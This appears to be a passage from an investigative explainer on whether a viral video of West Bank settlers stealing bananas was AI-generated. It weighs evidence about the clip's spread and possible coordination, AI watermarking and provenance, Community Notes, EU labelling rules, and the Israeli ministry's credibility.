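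Several later reports described violence against residents. Safa reported on 15 August that settlers had assaulted three people. Shfa, another Palestinian news site, reported on 8 September that an attack before dawn had injured a man and his son. On 23 October, Safa reported an attack on a house.

The table covers the eight incidents for which the source of the claim is clear.

| Date | Reported incident | Outlet | Source of the claim |
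|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Livestock let loose in crops | WAFA | Hajji |
| 15 June | Wheat fields burned, one man hurt in the hand | PNN | Unnamed local sources |
| 8 September | Man and his son injured | Shfa | Unnamed local sources |
| 15 October | Tractor and olives stolen | WAFA, Safa | Hajji |
| 4 November | Crop of about 250 banana trees stolen | WAFA | Unnamed local sources |
| 6 November | Olives stolen | WAFA | Unnamed local sources |
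| 19 November | Main water line cut | WAFA | Hajji |
| 6 December | Village repair crew attacked | Raya | Hajji |

These reports make the banana theft more plausible, because they include two other crop thefts in the same area within three weeks of it. But the eight reports are not all independent, because Hajji is the source for four of them and may be among the unnamed sources for the rest. Both outlets that reported the October theft relied on him, though Safa also named the owner of the tractor and olives as Husam Seif, a detail someone could check.

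The attack of 6 December should be the easiest to confirm. According to Hajji, the head of Burqa's council had gone to al-Mas'udiya with council members, engineers and technicians to restore water and electricity. As they were leaving, settlers came up behind them, sprayed pepper gas at two council members and ran away. PNN also reported that two council members suffered gas inhalation. A crew of public employees would have witnessed the attack, so an outside journalist could interview them separately and compare their accounts.

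Hajji told Raya that attacks had been going on for about three years and were meant to drive out the area's 13 families. He described al-Mas'udiya as the centre of about 10,000 dunams (ten square kilometres) of land with archaeological sites, parks and a large well that belongs to the municipality of Nablus. That would give settlers a motive to take control of the area, but Hajji was inferring their purpose, and thieves might also take bananas just to sell or eat them.

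### Settler attacks across the West Bank

Figures for the whole West Bank, which don't depend on Hajji's account, help show whether such an allegation is unusual. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, recorded more than 260 settler attacks that caused casualties or damaged property in October 2025, during that year's olive harvest. This was the highest monthly figure since it began counting in 2006. The figure is from a year before the banana video, but it shows that such attacks were already frequent. A raid that damaged a fence would meet OCHA's definition, so its records for November 2026 could provide separate confirmation of the theft.

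Official Palestinian counts are much higher, partly because they cover more. The Palestinian Authority's Wall and Settlement Resistance Commission recorded 1,659 "Israeli and colonist violations" in May 2026, according to a WAFA headline from 6 June. That total includes acts by the Israeli authorities as well as by settlers, so it isn't a count of settler attacks and can't be compared directly with OCHA's figure.

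Some Israelis dispute the UN's data on settler violence. Regavim, an Israeli organisation that supports settlement, argues that the figures are inflated by events most people wouldn't call attacks, such as visits by Jews to the Temple Mount, the Jerusalem holy site that Muslims call al-Haram al-Sharif. Even if Regavim is right, its objection has little bearing on crop theft, which anyone would call an offence. Israel's army and its internal security service, the Shin Bet, keep their own records of what they call nationalist crime by Israelis in the West Bank. The dispute is mostly about how common such attacks are and how well Israel deals with them.

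Israeli police records may not settle whether this theft took place. Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group that follows such cases, found that police had closed about 94% of the investigations it monitored between 2005 and 2024 without an indictment. Many Palestinians don't file complaints at all. A lack of charges over the bananas would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody stole them.

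## How did the video spread, and was the spread coordinated?

The banana video passed 1.5 million views within about a day of appearing on X, but the published evidence doesn't show that anyone coordinated its spread. The ministry found some identical captions and suspected that some of the accounts were bots. Either an organised campaign or ordinary users copying a video that made them angry could produce both. The press accounts don't identify who made the clip.

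### From the first post to other accounts

The ministry traced the clip to a post on X, from which it spread to other accounts. Baruch's English article says these accounts "reposted" it, but his Hebrew original uses a word that means "copied". Reposting on X shows followers the original post, including its caption, and any views count toward that post. Copying can mean downloading the clip and uploading it in a new post, which has its own view count and needs a caption to be written or pasted in.

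If the accounts had only used X's repost button, the identical captions would not be evidence of coordination, because X would have carried the caption over automatically. But the captions matched only "in some cases", so at least some accounts probably uploaded the clip themselves.

The largest account mentioned has about 774,000 followers. Baruch doesn't name it or say how many views its post received. Many followers miss any given post, and people who don't follow the account can also see it. If 30% of the followers saw the post once, that would be about 232,000 views, or 15% of the total. The true share could be much higher or lower.

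If one popular account brought in most of the views, a few dozen small accounts suspected of being bots added little, unless their likes and reposts helped push the clip into other people's feeds. The ministry could have checked whether one account did, because X shows each post's view count to anyone on the site.

### What counts as a view?

The 1.5 million figure is a total across several platforms, but the press accounts name only X. Platforms count views differently, and the usual public counters don't measure how many people watched a video to the end.

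According to X's *About view counts*, a post gains a view whenever a logged-in user sees it, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile. The user doesn't have to play the video. Someone who sees the post on a computer and again on a phone counts twice, and authors add to the count by looking at their own posts. But X doesn't count people who see a post embedded in another website.

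Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view every time a Short (a video of up to three minutes) starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. Tubefilter (2025), a site that covers the online video industry, quotes a similar definition from Instagram and notes that TikTok has been less open about its method. Winnin, a video analytics company, quotes a TikTok definition for advertisers that excludes replays, but it isn't clear that TikTok's public counter works the same way.

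| Platform | What adds a view | Do repeats count? |
|---|---|---|
| X | A logged-in user sees the post | Yes |
| YouTube Shorts | The video starts | Yes |
| Instagram Reels | The video starts | Yes |
| TikTok | The video starts | Unclear |

Better measures exist, but outsiders usually can't see them. Meta's *Instagram Media Insights* describes two that Instagram gives to account owners. One is "reach", an estimate of how many different users saw a video. The other is the share of views in which the user skipped the video within the first three seconds.

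Far fewer than 1.5 million people may have believed the banana video, despite its 1.5 million views. To estimate the number roughly, suppose that each person saw the clip 1.5 times on average, counting copies on different platforms, so that one million people saw it. If 40% of them swiped away within three seconds, 600,000 remain. Participants in the survey by Sarfraz and colleagues took about 43% of AI clips for real, and at that rate about 260,000 people would have believed the video.

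The first two numbers are invented, and the third may not carry over from a survey to a social media feed. People scrolling through X aren't expecting a test, and the caption told them what they were supposedly seeing, so more of them may have believed it. Replies calling the clip fake could have led fewer to believe it. The clip may also have gained many more views after 17 November, the date of the ministry's figure.

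### How researchers test for coordination

Spread is coordinated here if accounts act together while appearing to be independent. A charity that openly asks its supporters to share a video doesn't meet this definition, because it isn't hiding the connection. Researchers can seldom observe the planning, so they look for patterns that independent users would be unlikely to produce.

Identical captions are better evidence of coordination when they are long and have odd wording or a repeated typing error than when they are short and obvious. The order of the posts also matters. If one user follows another and posts the same words an hour later, the second user probably copied the first. Matching captions are more suspicious when they come from accounts with no visible connection, before the first post has attracted much attention. The ministry reported some exact matches, but Baruch doesn't give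 the caption, the number of matches or their order.

Some accounts will post the same video at nearly the same time by chance. If 40 accounts upload a clip at random times over 24 hours, we should expect about one pair to post within a minute of each other, because there are 780 possible pairs and each has about a 1 in 720 chance. If all 40 post during the same four busy hours, we should expect six or seven such pairs. Ten accounts posting in the same minute would be much harder to explain by chance. The press accounts give dates for the banana video but no times, so an outsider can't test for this kind of clustering.

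Researchers can't establish a lasting connection between accounts from one video, so they often go through weeks or months of posts and count how many times each pair of accounts shared the same thing. They give more weight to obscure items because two unconnected accounts are much more likely to share the same famous clip than the same little-known one.

The ministry could have used the fake olive tree video from October for this test. Suppose that 40 accounts posted the banana video, and that 5% of accounts that regularly post about the West Bank had posted the olive tree video. About two of the 40 would have posted both by chance. If 20 had posted both, that would suggest a connection, though they might just follow the same popular account. Nothing in the press coverage indicates that the ministry compared the two sets of accounts.

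Unconnected users sharing a popular video could produce any of these patterns. A fair test would compare the banana video with a genuine West Bank clip from the same month that had a similar number of views, measuring how many copies of each had identical captions and how close together they were posted. If a quarter of the copies shared a caption in both cases, the shared captions would not be evidence of a campaign. The press accounts mention no such comparison.

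The Arabic hashtags are also weak evidence of coordination. They referred to al-Mas'udiya, hilltop activists and banana growing, which are the subjects of the video. The Arabic headline of WAFA's 4 November report on the theft already contained the words for bananas and al-Mas'udiya, and Arabic media have long had a term for the hilltop youth. Independent users could easily have chosen the same tags. A new and unusual slogan would be stronger evidence.

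### Bots and foreign accounts

Investigators usually suspect an account of being a bot because it posts around the clock or hundreds of times a day, is very new, or has a generated profile picture. Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Some campaigners post hundreds of times a day, and people who fear reprisals often hide their names and faces.

The presence of bots also wouldn't prove that the spread was coordinated. A bot that reposts everything with a certain hashtag could share the banana video without anyone deciding to promote it, and people could coordinate a campaign without using bots. The ministry suspected "some" of the accounts, which could mean a few or hundreds.

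The reported findings on the banana video are less specific than a September 2026 finding about a different set of accounts. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?*, reported that the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter had found more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. They promoted messages from Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party led by Itamar Ben-Gvir, and attacked its rivals and allies. The reported findings on the banana video include no count of accounts, no shared false identity and no consistent political line apart from the accusation in the caption.

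We can infer little about coordination from the accounts' countries. Many people in all five countries that Baruch lists, from Brazil to Pakistan, post about the Palestinians without anyone directing them. Accounts run from one office might cluster in one country, although the group running them could disguise their locations. It would be more suspicious if the accounts had pretended to be somewhere else, as in the ministry's earlier analysis of accounts that claimed to post from Gaza, but Baruch's article doesn't say that these accounts did.

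The Arab fact-checking site Misbar (2025) found a clearer mismatch among accounts posting AI-generated videos of storm damage in Gaza. Of the five TikTok accounts it checked, four had "gaza" in their names, but three of the five were based in Pakistan, one in the United States and one in Thailand. The sample is tiny, and the accounts' locations don't show why they posted the videos. The people running them may have sympathised with Gaza, wanted an audience, or both.

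### Campaign, sympathy or money?

Some coverage, such as the C14 story that Words Matter reposted, treated the spread as an organised campaign. Cohen Scali's remark about networks of accounts came close to that claim, but the findings in Baruch's article don't show that anyone directed the accounts.

The Egyptian news site Al Manassa says three groups spread AI-made content: creators who want money, states that want political influence, and ordinary users who believe what they see and pass it on. It says the last group numbers in the thousands and sometimes millions. All three could have helped spread the banana video, so evidence that a few accounts belonged to a campaign wouldn't show that the campaign generated most of the views.

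Ordinary copying is easy to explain, because the clip seemed to confirm what many users already believed about settlers, and copying a caption is easier than writing one. The overconfidence that *Sure Enough to Share?* linked to sharing may also contribute.

An account's past posts can show whether it supports a political cause. In June 2026, an AI-generated clip purported to show Israeli soldiers wrecking a church in southern Lebanon. The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Israeli soldiers vandalising a church in Lebanon is doctored* (2026) identified pro-Palestinian and pro-Iranian users among those who shared it, based on their earlier posts. Sympathy is therefore a plausible motive, but past posts can't rule out coordination, because an organised campaign would also choose accounts with a consistent political line.

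Money is a realistic motive because X shares revenue with some users. In March 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who posted videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose these payments for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. They could still share the videos (404 Media, 2026). The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* gives Bier's reason, that people need authentic information during a war. This penalty suggests that X thought some people posted such videos for money. But the rule may not cover a video of civilians stealing fruit, so someone who posted the banana video might have kept their payments.

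One clip wouldn't earn much, though. X doesn't pay a fixed rate per view, but at an assumed $20 per million views, all 1.5 million views of the banana video would earn $30. On YouTube, one way for a channel to qualify for a share of advertising revenue is to have 1,000 subscribers and 10 million valid Shorts views within 90 days. If a single channel had received every view of the video, it would have had 15% of the views it needed. People who post for income therefore need a steady supply of popular clips, which is usually visible on their accounts.

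The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Data | Organised campaign | Ordinary copying | Posting for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Bursts of posts within seconds or minutes | Posts follow links between users | Posts appear once the clip is doing well |
| Earlier posts | The same accounts repeatedly share the same items | Similar politics, but varied items | Viral clips on many subjects |
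| Account records | Shared devices, phone numbers or creation dates | Little in common | Enrolment in revenue sharing |

Anyone who knows which accounts to check can see most of their posting times and earlier posts, while X holds the records of devices and payments. The ministry presumably has at least some of the posting times, since it needed to compare them to identify the first post. The press accounts don't mention a published list of accounts, links or timestamps, but the ministry's own document may contain one.

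Ordinary copying best explains most of the spread on present evidence. It accounts for the repeated captions, the obvious hashtags and the users in several countries, and it doesn't require an organiser, whom nobody has identified. The suspected bots are the main reason for doubt. If the ministry published their names and records showed that they had promoted the same videos within minutes of each other for months, a coordinated campaign would become much more likely.

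### Who made the video?

The press coverage doesn't identify who made the video or which account first posted it on X. The owner of that account may not have made the video, and could have found it on TikTok, on Telegram or in a private WhatsApp group, where an investigator searching public posts might never see it. A cropped edge or a covered logo in the earliest known copy would suggest that an older copy exists.

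The video's maker may not have meant to deceive anyone. People use AI to illustrate events that nobody filmed, and someone could have posted the clip with a label saying it was AI-generated. Another user could then have started the deception by reposting it without the label and adding the accusation against hilltop activists.

Company records could help trace the clip's maker. If it came from a commercial generator, the operator may have a record of the request and the account that made it. X may have an email address, a phone number and login records for the first poster. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the ministry asked for these records. Requests for them might also fail, because someone who ran an open-source generator on their own computer would leave no record of it with a company.

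## How were similar videos exposed, and would a watermark have helped here?

Google's watermarks have helped expose several fake videos of conflicts in the Middle East, reportedly including the olive tree video that the ministry compared to the banana video. A watermark would have helped here only if the video's generator had added one and someone had looked for it. By November 2026, anyone with a copy of the clip could check it for Google's invisible watermark in a few minutes. The press accounts don't mention such a check, or a label, user-written note or removal on any platform.

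### The olive tree video

Searches did not find France 24's report on the olive tree video, so the ministry's summary, as relayed by Baruch, is the only account found. According to the summary, the clip appeared on X, was generated with Gemini, and had a "like" sticker over the watermark. It leaves out who posted the clip, how many views it had, and how France 24 knew what was under the sticker.

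France 24 might have found an earlier copy without the sticker, or noticed part of the logo showing at its edge. More likely, it checked for the invisible watermark that Google's tools also add. That mark covers the whole frame, so a sticker in one corner doesn't hide it. If France 24 did this, its finding is much better supported than the ministry's about the banana video, because compression can distort a hand but can't add Google's watermark.

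The sticker is weaker evidence, because people put "like" stickers on videos to ask for likes, and one could cover a logo by accident. It's more suspicious if it stays in the logo's corner for the whole clip. Someone who covered the logo on purpose must have known that the video was AI-made, so a sticker can also be evidence of intent. The press coverage doesn't mention a sticker, a blurred patch or a cropped edge on the banana video.

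### Al-Aqsa, Damascus and Tel Aviv

In April 2025, extremist pro-settler accounts shared an AI-generated video of the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, Islam's third-holiest site, burning and being replaced by a new Jewish temple. The caption was "Next Year in Jerusalem, Messiah Now", according to The New Arab's *Arab countries condemn Israeli settlers for video depicting Al-Aqsa destruction* (2025). Nobody needed a detector to know the video was fake, since the mosque was still standing and the caption presented its destruction as a hope for the future. The article gives no view count, but the Palestinian foreign ministry, Jordan and Qatar had condemned the video by 20 April.

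Some of the coverage was still misleading about who had published the video, and an AI label wouldn't have corrected that. The OECD's *AI-Generated Video Fuels Tension Over Al-Aqsa Mosque* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists ten Arabic articles from 19 to 21 April. One headline said "the occupation", which usually means the Israeli state, had published the video.

The videos of Israeli strikes on Damascus in July 2025 were more deceptive. EBU Spotlight examined five TikTok videos, including the one of the defence ministry that had no Google watermark. The first came from an account that seemed to post only AI-generated videos of extreme weather and war. The video's caption included the hashtag #RealFootage, and the picture had the logo of a news channel that a reverse image search couldn't find. A second account, which had posted similar scenes from Ukraine, Iran and New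 Mexico, used the same caption.

| Video | AI label from the user | Visible Google logo | Invisible Google watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Syria Today", with a news channel logo | Yes | Not mentioned | Found |
| Burning building and rubble | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Found |
| Strike at night | No | Not mentioned | Found |
| Mushroom cloud over a city | No | Yes | Found |
| Projectile hitting the defence ministry | Yes | Not mentioned | Not found |

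The labels and the watermark identified different videos. The night-time clip had no label, but its account had "ai" in its name, and the real news footage of the escalation was from daytime. The defence ministry clip had a label but no watermark. The mushroom cloud clip had reached almost 135,000 views, the only figure EBU Spotlight gives. The labels were very small, and the comments suggested that many viewers had missed them.

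The Tel Aviv video, which showed missiles falling on the city, spread much further. A post on X on 3 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, captioned it "Tel Aviv, stripped of illusion, as you have never witnessed it". Lax (2026), in *‘Tel Aviv Destroyed’*, reported that it got millions of views within a couple of days and fooled a former French ambassador to Israel. Lax writes for HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it considers anti-Israel bias, but the BBC's verification team also identified the clip as fake. According to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, the BBC found it in more than 300 posts, with tens of thousands of shares. When some users asked Grok whether the video was real, it answered incorrectly in several cases that it was.

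Neither Lax nor the coverage of the BBC's work explains how the Tel Aviv video was exposed. Lax does cite a different fake from the same week. Tal Hagin, the analyst who spoke to BOOM about the Netanyahu rumours, traced it to June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran. An older copy can disprove a caption without technical analysis, because footage from June 2025 can't show an attack in March 2026.

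These videos served different purposes. The Tel Aviv clip exaggerated Iran's success, the al-Aqsa clip promoted the aims of Jewish extremists, and the accounts behind the first two Damascus clips seem to have used any disaster they could find to get attention. Governments and their allies also make such material. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) refers to an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes a New York Times investigation that found more than 110 fake images and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 war and suggested that Iran was using them deliberately.

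In a comparable case from April 2026, a genuine photograph of an Israeli soldier vandalising a statue of the crucifixion went viral. An account on X then posted two images that seemed to show the same soldier washing the statue and kneeling before it. *FAKE Images Show IDF Soldier Repairing Crucifixion Statue He Vandalized* (Thompson, 2026) reported that Gemini found Google's watermark in both. The two images were fake, but that was no reason to doubt the vandalism, which Netanyahu himself had condemned.

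### Visible marks

A visible mark is a logo or a line of text that the generator draws on the picture. Google puts one on many videos from Veo, its video generator, although it has exempted some of its highest-paying subscribers. Viewers can see the mark without software, and it survives compression if it is large enough.

A visible logo is also the easiest mark to lose, as the olive tree video apparently showed, and it can appear on a video that didn't come from the generator. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, examined a clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole in Mexico City, with a Veo logo in the bottom right corner. Annie Lab treated the logo as only one indication, because anyone can add one, including someone who wants to discredit genuine footage of a theft.

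Creators sometimes add their own marks. Annie Lab (2026) found the name "Nanang Kocim" on another viral clip and traced it to the creator's Facebook account, where the original post had an AI label. People who shared the clip elsewhere did not include the label, which may also have happened with the banana video.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark spreads a faint pattern across the whole picture. In a simplified version, the generator uses a secret key to assign a plus or a minus at random to each of a frame's million pixels. It then makes the plus pixels one level brighter and the minus pixels one level darker on a scale of 256, a change too small to see.

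The detector has the same key. It adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts that of the minus pixels. In an unmarked frame, the two sums nearly cancel. If the pixels typically vary by about 20 levels, the remainder is usually within 20,000 or so of zero. In a marked frame, every pixel adds one to the remainder, so the remainder is about a million, or 50 times as much.

This large margin lets the mark survive damage. If compression destroyed 90% of the pattern, the remainder would still be about 100,000, which only about one in 3.5 million unmarked frames would reach. A sticker over 5% of the picture would make almost no difference.

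SynthID, Google's watermark, uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One adds the mark and the other looks for it. Google trains them together on cropped, compressed or otherwise altered pictures so that they learn a mark that survives such changes. Google also watermarks audio. Hany Farid's team found SynthID in both the audio and the video of a fake clip of a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Japan, according to Full Fact's *Video shared with claims it shows a large ‘pro-Palestine’ demo in Japan*.

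Finding SynthID is strong evidence that someone used one of Google's AI tools on the file, but it doesn't prove that the whole scene is invented. Annie Lab notes that Google adds the mark to content its tools modify as well as content they create. Real footage sharpened with a Google tool could therefore test positive. An investigator would then need the original file or a close look at which parts of the picture had changed.

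A SynthID check may find nothing because a camera filmed the event, because another company's generator made the video, or because the watermark was there but didn't survive. The check can't distinguish these cases, so EBU Spotlight had to examine the defence ministry video frame by frame. The user had labelled that clip as AI-generated, so anyone who took the missing watermark as proof that the footage was real would have been wrong.

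People who use Gemini to run the check could also mistake a chatbot's guess for a watermark result. Gemini provides access to Google's watermark detector, but it can also guess whether a video looks real. Only the watermark result has the strength described above, and the guess may be no better than Grok's.

### Signed provenance data

Provenance data works differently, because it is a record attached to the file and not a pattern in the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The process has four steps:

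1. A camera, generator or editing program writes down what it did, such as "created with AI" or "cropped".
2. It computes a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and uses a public certificate to check the signature.

If both checks succeed, the viewer knows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Programs that later edit the file can add their own signed entries, which gives the file a history.

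A valid signature doesn't mean the caption is true. A signed recording of a banana harvest could still carry a caption calling the farm workers thieves. A signature is also useful only if the signer keeps its key secret and the viewer trusts whoever issued the certificate.

Signed data is more useful than a watermark for proving that footage is real. A watermark can only link a file to a generator, while a camera that supports C2PA can sign a video as it records. A video from al-Mas'udiya with a signed time and place would be much better evidence of the theft than an ordinary clip. But most phones don't sign their videos, so a missing signature is no reason to suspect a farmer of faking a video.

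The record is also easily lost. Many platforms discard it when they compress an upload, and recording a video from a screen produces a new file without it. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by uploading an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

### How common and how robust are these marks?

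Google said in November 2025 that it had put SynthID on more than 20 billion pieces of content, but that count doesn't measure what share of all AI content is marked. Researchers at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators in early 2025 and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. That figure covers only images and is nearly two years old. Legal pressure has grown since then, including in China, which has required both visible and hidden labels on AI content since September 2025.

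Open-source generators are the main gap in marking AI videos, because users run the software on their own computers and can often turn off any marking it includes. Rules for companies may raise the share of AI videos that carry a mark, but they may not affect people who deliberately choose a generator that adds none.

Google says SynthID on video survives cropping, filters, compression and changes of frame rate. The four marked videos from Damascus partly support this, because the mark was still detectable after TikTok had processed them. But they don't show how often the mark survives, because a Google video that had lost its mark would look just like one from another generator. Deliberate removal is a greater problem than ordinary reposting. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that they could remove invisible watermarks from images more than half the time. Other researchers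 have forged such marks on real pictures, so even finding a mark doesn't quite prove that a picture is AI-generated.

### What X and other platforms required

X's March 2026 rule on undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict was its first to require any AI disclosure, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. The rule applied only to accounts that earn money from X, as heise online's *X requires AI labeling for war videos* notes. X may have changed these terms by November.

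X said it would find violations through user-written notes and metadata or other signals from AI tools, so a clip with neither could easily go undetected. About a week after the announcement, Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* described AI videos on X of captured American troops, burning embassies and an Israeli city in ruins. A week was too soon to judge the rule's long-term effect, but the threat of losing payments didn't stop such videos immediately.

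X also has a broader policy against deceptive media. In November 2025, users noticed a "manipulated media" label under some posts and a warning when they tried to share them, according to MEXC's *X introduces new 'manipulated media' label to flag doctored images and videos* (2025). This label would suit the banana video better than the payment rule, because it isn't limited to war footage or paid accounts. It isn't clear how X chose which posts to label or how many it labeled.

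By 2024, TikTok, YouTube and Meta had all begun asking users to label realistic AI-generated video. TikTok also bans some AI content, including fake scenes of crisis events. The Damascus videos show the weakness of relying on users. At least two of the five had no label, and one labelled clip was also presented as real footage. UNB reported that neither TikTok nor Meta replied when the BBC asked them in March 2026 whether they would introduce penalties like X's.

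### How user-written notes work

Community Notes on X lets volunteers propose short corrections to posts and rate one another's proposals. X looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another, rather than simply counting votes.

The core of the method is an equation that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

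A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. If only one camp likes a note, the software attributes most of that support to shared viewpoint. If both camps like it, the support raises the note's helpfulness score, and X generally shows the note once that score reaches 0.40.

Suppose raters fall into two opposing camps, and the baseline and average generosity add up to 0.3. In a simplified version of the calculation, a note that 75% of each camp finds helpful scores 0.75 minus 0.3, or 0.45, and X shows it. Another note has 90 raters from one camp, who all find it helpful, and ten from the other, of whom only one does. Although 91% of all raters find it helpful, the average of the two camps' rates (100% and 10%) is 55%, so it scores 0.25 and X doesn't show it.

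A note on the banana video would have needed support from some raters who usually side with the Palestinians and some who usually side with Israel. That support might have been hard to get if the note had cited only an Israeli ministry. A watermark would have made agreement easier, because raters could have checked for it themselves without trusting either side.

Notes are also slow to appear. Bloomberg analysed notes on false posts about the Israel–Hamas war in 2023 and found that a typical note took more than seven hours to appear. X has since allowed AI tools to draft notes, which may have made the system faster. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford reported in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but only by about 12% over a post's lifetime, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

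If the banana video's first 1.5 million views had come at a steady rate over 24 hours, a note added after seven hours would have been too late for about 440,000 of them. If the rate of new views had halved every six hours, which is closer to the usual pattern for viral posts, the note would have been too late for about 890,000. X can attach a note to the video itself, so that it also appears on other X posts with the same clip. This would have helped here because several accounts probably uploaded their own copies, but it wouldn't have helped on other platforms.

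### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that provide generators and on people who use them. Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a format that software can read, so that they can be detected as AI-made. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible, but the article doesn't require a particular technique such as SynthID or C2PA.

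The Act requires users to disclose that a "deep fake" is AI-generated. Its definition includes video that resembles existing places or events and would wrongly seem authentic, which would fit an AI-generated clip of a raid in al-Mas'udiya. But the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private individual who made the banana video would probably not have had to label it. A media company or a paid campaign would have had to, if the Act applied to them.

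These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that became law in July, gave providers whose generators were on the EU market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The European Commission had originally proposed February 2027. The banana video began to spread 16 days before the December deadline, so the provider of an older generator could still lawfully have left it unmarked.

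Article 50 also doesn't require X to show users the marks it finds. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create for public debate, and lists prominent labels on deep fakes as one possible measure. A hidden mark in the banana video would therefore have helped an investigator, but might not have warned people scrolling past it.

### What would a check of the banana video show?

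The ministry knew that watermarks could matter, because it cited France 24's finding about the olive tree video. It would presumably have mentioned a watermark in the banana video, since this would have been its best evidence, so either it didn't check for one or it found none. Baruch's description of software that found "anomalies" fits a detector that looks for visual errors, not a watermark check.

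The value of a watermark check can be estimated like that of the other evidence, here with invented numbers. Suppose that Google's tools make 40% of fake clips like this one, and that the watermark survives reposting 90% of the time. A check would then be positive for 36% of fakes. Suppose also that one real clip in 1,000 has the watermark because someone edited it with a Google tool. A positive result would then multiply the odds that the clip is AI-made by 360, raising a 20% starting probability to about 99%.

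A negative result would change the odds much less. It would occur for 64% of fakes and almost all real clips, so it would multiply the odds that the clip is fake by 0.64. In the earlier example, where a tool that changed shape brought the probability of a fake to 88%, a negative watermark check would lower it to 83%. The tool's change of shape would still need an explanation, and the clip could have come from one of the many generators that don't use SynthID.

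The English warning line above Arutz Sheva's articles may be the outlet's own, since the articles don't attribute it to X. It does read like a platform label or a user's note, though.

An outsider could settle part of this with the address of the first post, which the press accounts don't give. X publishes Community Notes data, including notes that never reached the threshold for being shown, so anyone could look up whether a volunteer had proposed a note on the post, and whether and when X showed it. The post's page would also show whether the post was still online and whether it had a label, though if the post was gone, its author could have deleted it or X could have removed it.

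## How much weight does the ministry's word carry?

Searches found no outside check of the banana video, so people who heard that it was fake mostly had to take the ministry's word for it. That word alone deserves limited weight, because the ministry had a stake in the answer and two newspapers reported in 2024 that it had secretly paid for a campaign of fake social media accounts. The ministry denies this. Its description of the errors in the video deserves more weight, because anyone with a copy of the clip can check it.

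### The ministry's interest in the case

The ministry's work includes defending Israel's reputation abroad, and the video appeared to show Israelis committing a crime. The ministry therefore had an interest in the video being proven fake, since a real one would embarrass the government.

The ministry also runs campaigns. The American journalist Lee Fang quotes Hadas Maimon, the ministry's head of public awareness, who told a parliamentary hearing in March 2025 that the ministry had been leading "a major campaign" on UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, for almost a year. So the ministry judges whether hostile content is authentic while also trying to win the debates which that content influences.

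A good record of spotting fakes would make up for some of this, but the ministry has little record to judge. The only earlier fake video Baruch mentions is the one of the olive trees, which France 24 exposed. The ministry's analysis of accounts that claimed to post from Gaza is easier to assess, because it used a public feature of X. Ynetnews went further than the ministry's finding with its headline that most of these accounts were run from abroad, because the ministry had also counted accounts in unverified locations.

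### The STOIC campaign

In June 2024, the New York Times and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the ministry had hired STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, to secretly influence American politicians and the public. The reported budget was about $2 million.

The Times reported, in an article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that the campaign began in October 2023. At its peak, it used hundreds of fake accounts that posed as Americans on X, Facebook and Instagram. The accounts urged members of Congress, particularly Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military. ChatGPT wrote many of the posts, and three fake news sites published pro-Israel articles in English. Michigan Public (2024) reported that FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog, had linked five websites to the firm. FakeReporter later investigated the accounts promoting Ben-Gvir's party.

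The evidence that STOIC ran the network is strong because two technology companies reached that conclusion from their own data. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) reports that Meta removed more than 500 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group, and that OpenAI found the network had used its tools to write content. DFRLab, a research unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, had investigated the network before Meta acted. Meta also sent STOIC a cease-and-desist order, according to DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024).

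Meta's and OpenAI's reported findings do not identify who paid STOIC. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) says the two companies named the firm, while the Times, Haaretz and FakeReporter named the ministry as its funder. The Times said it had verified the government's role with documents and with four current and former members of the ministry. The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign* also says documents show the ministry hired STOIC.

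The ministry denied involvement, according to Ynet's *Israel runs covert influence campaign targeting US lawmakers, report*, and Chikli, who was already the minister, denied the reports. JNS wrote that Israel had "vigorously" rejected the Times report as false. The ministry did not answer questions from CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity news site, which pointed out that hiring private firms gives governments some plausible deniability.

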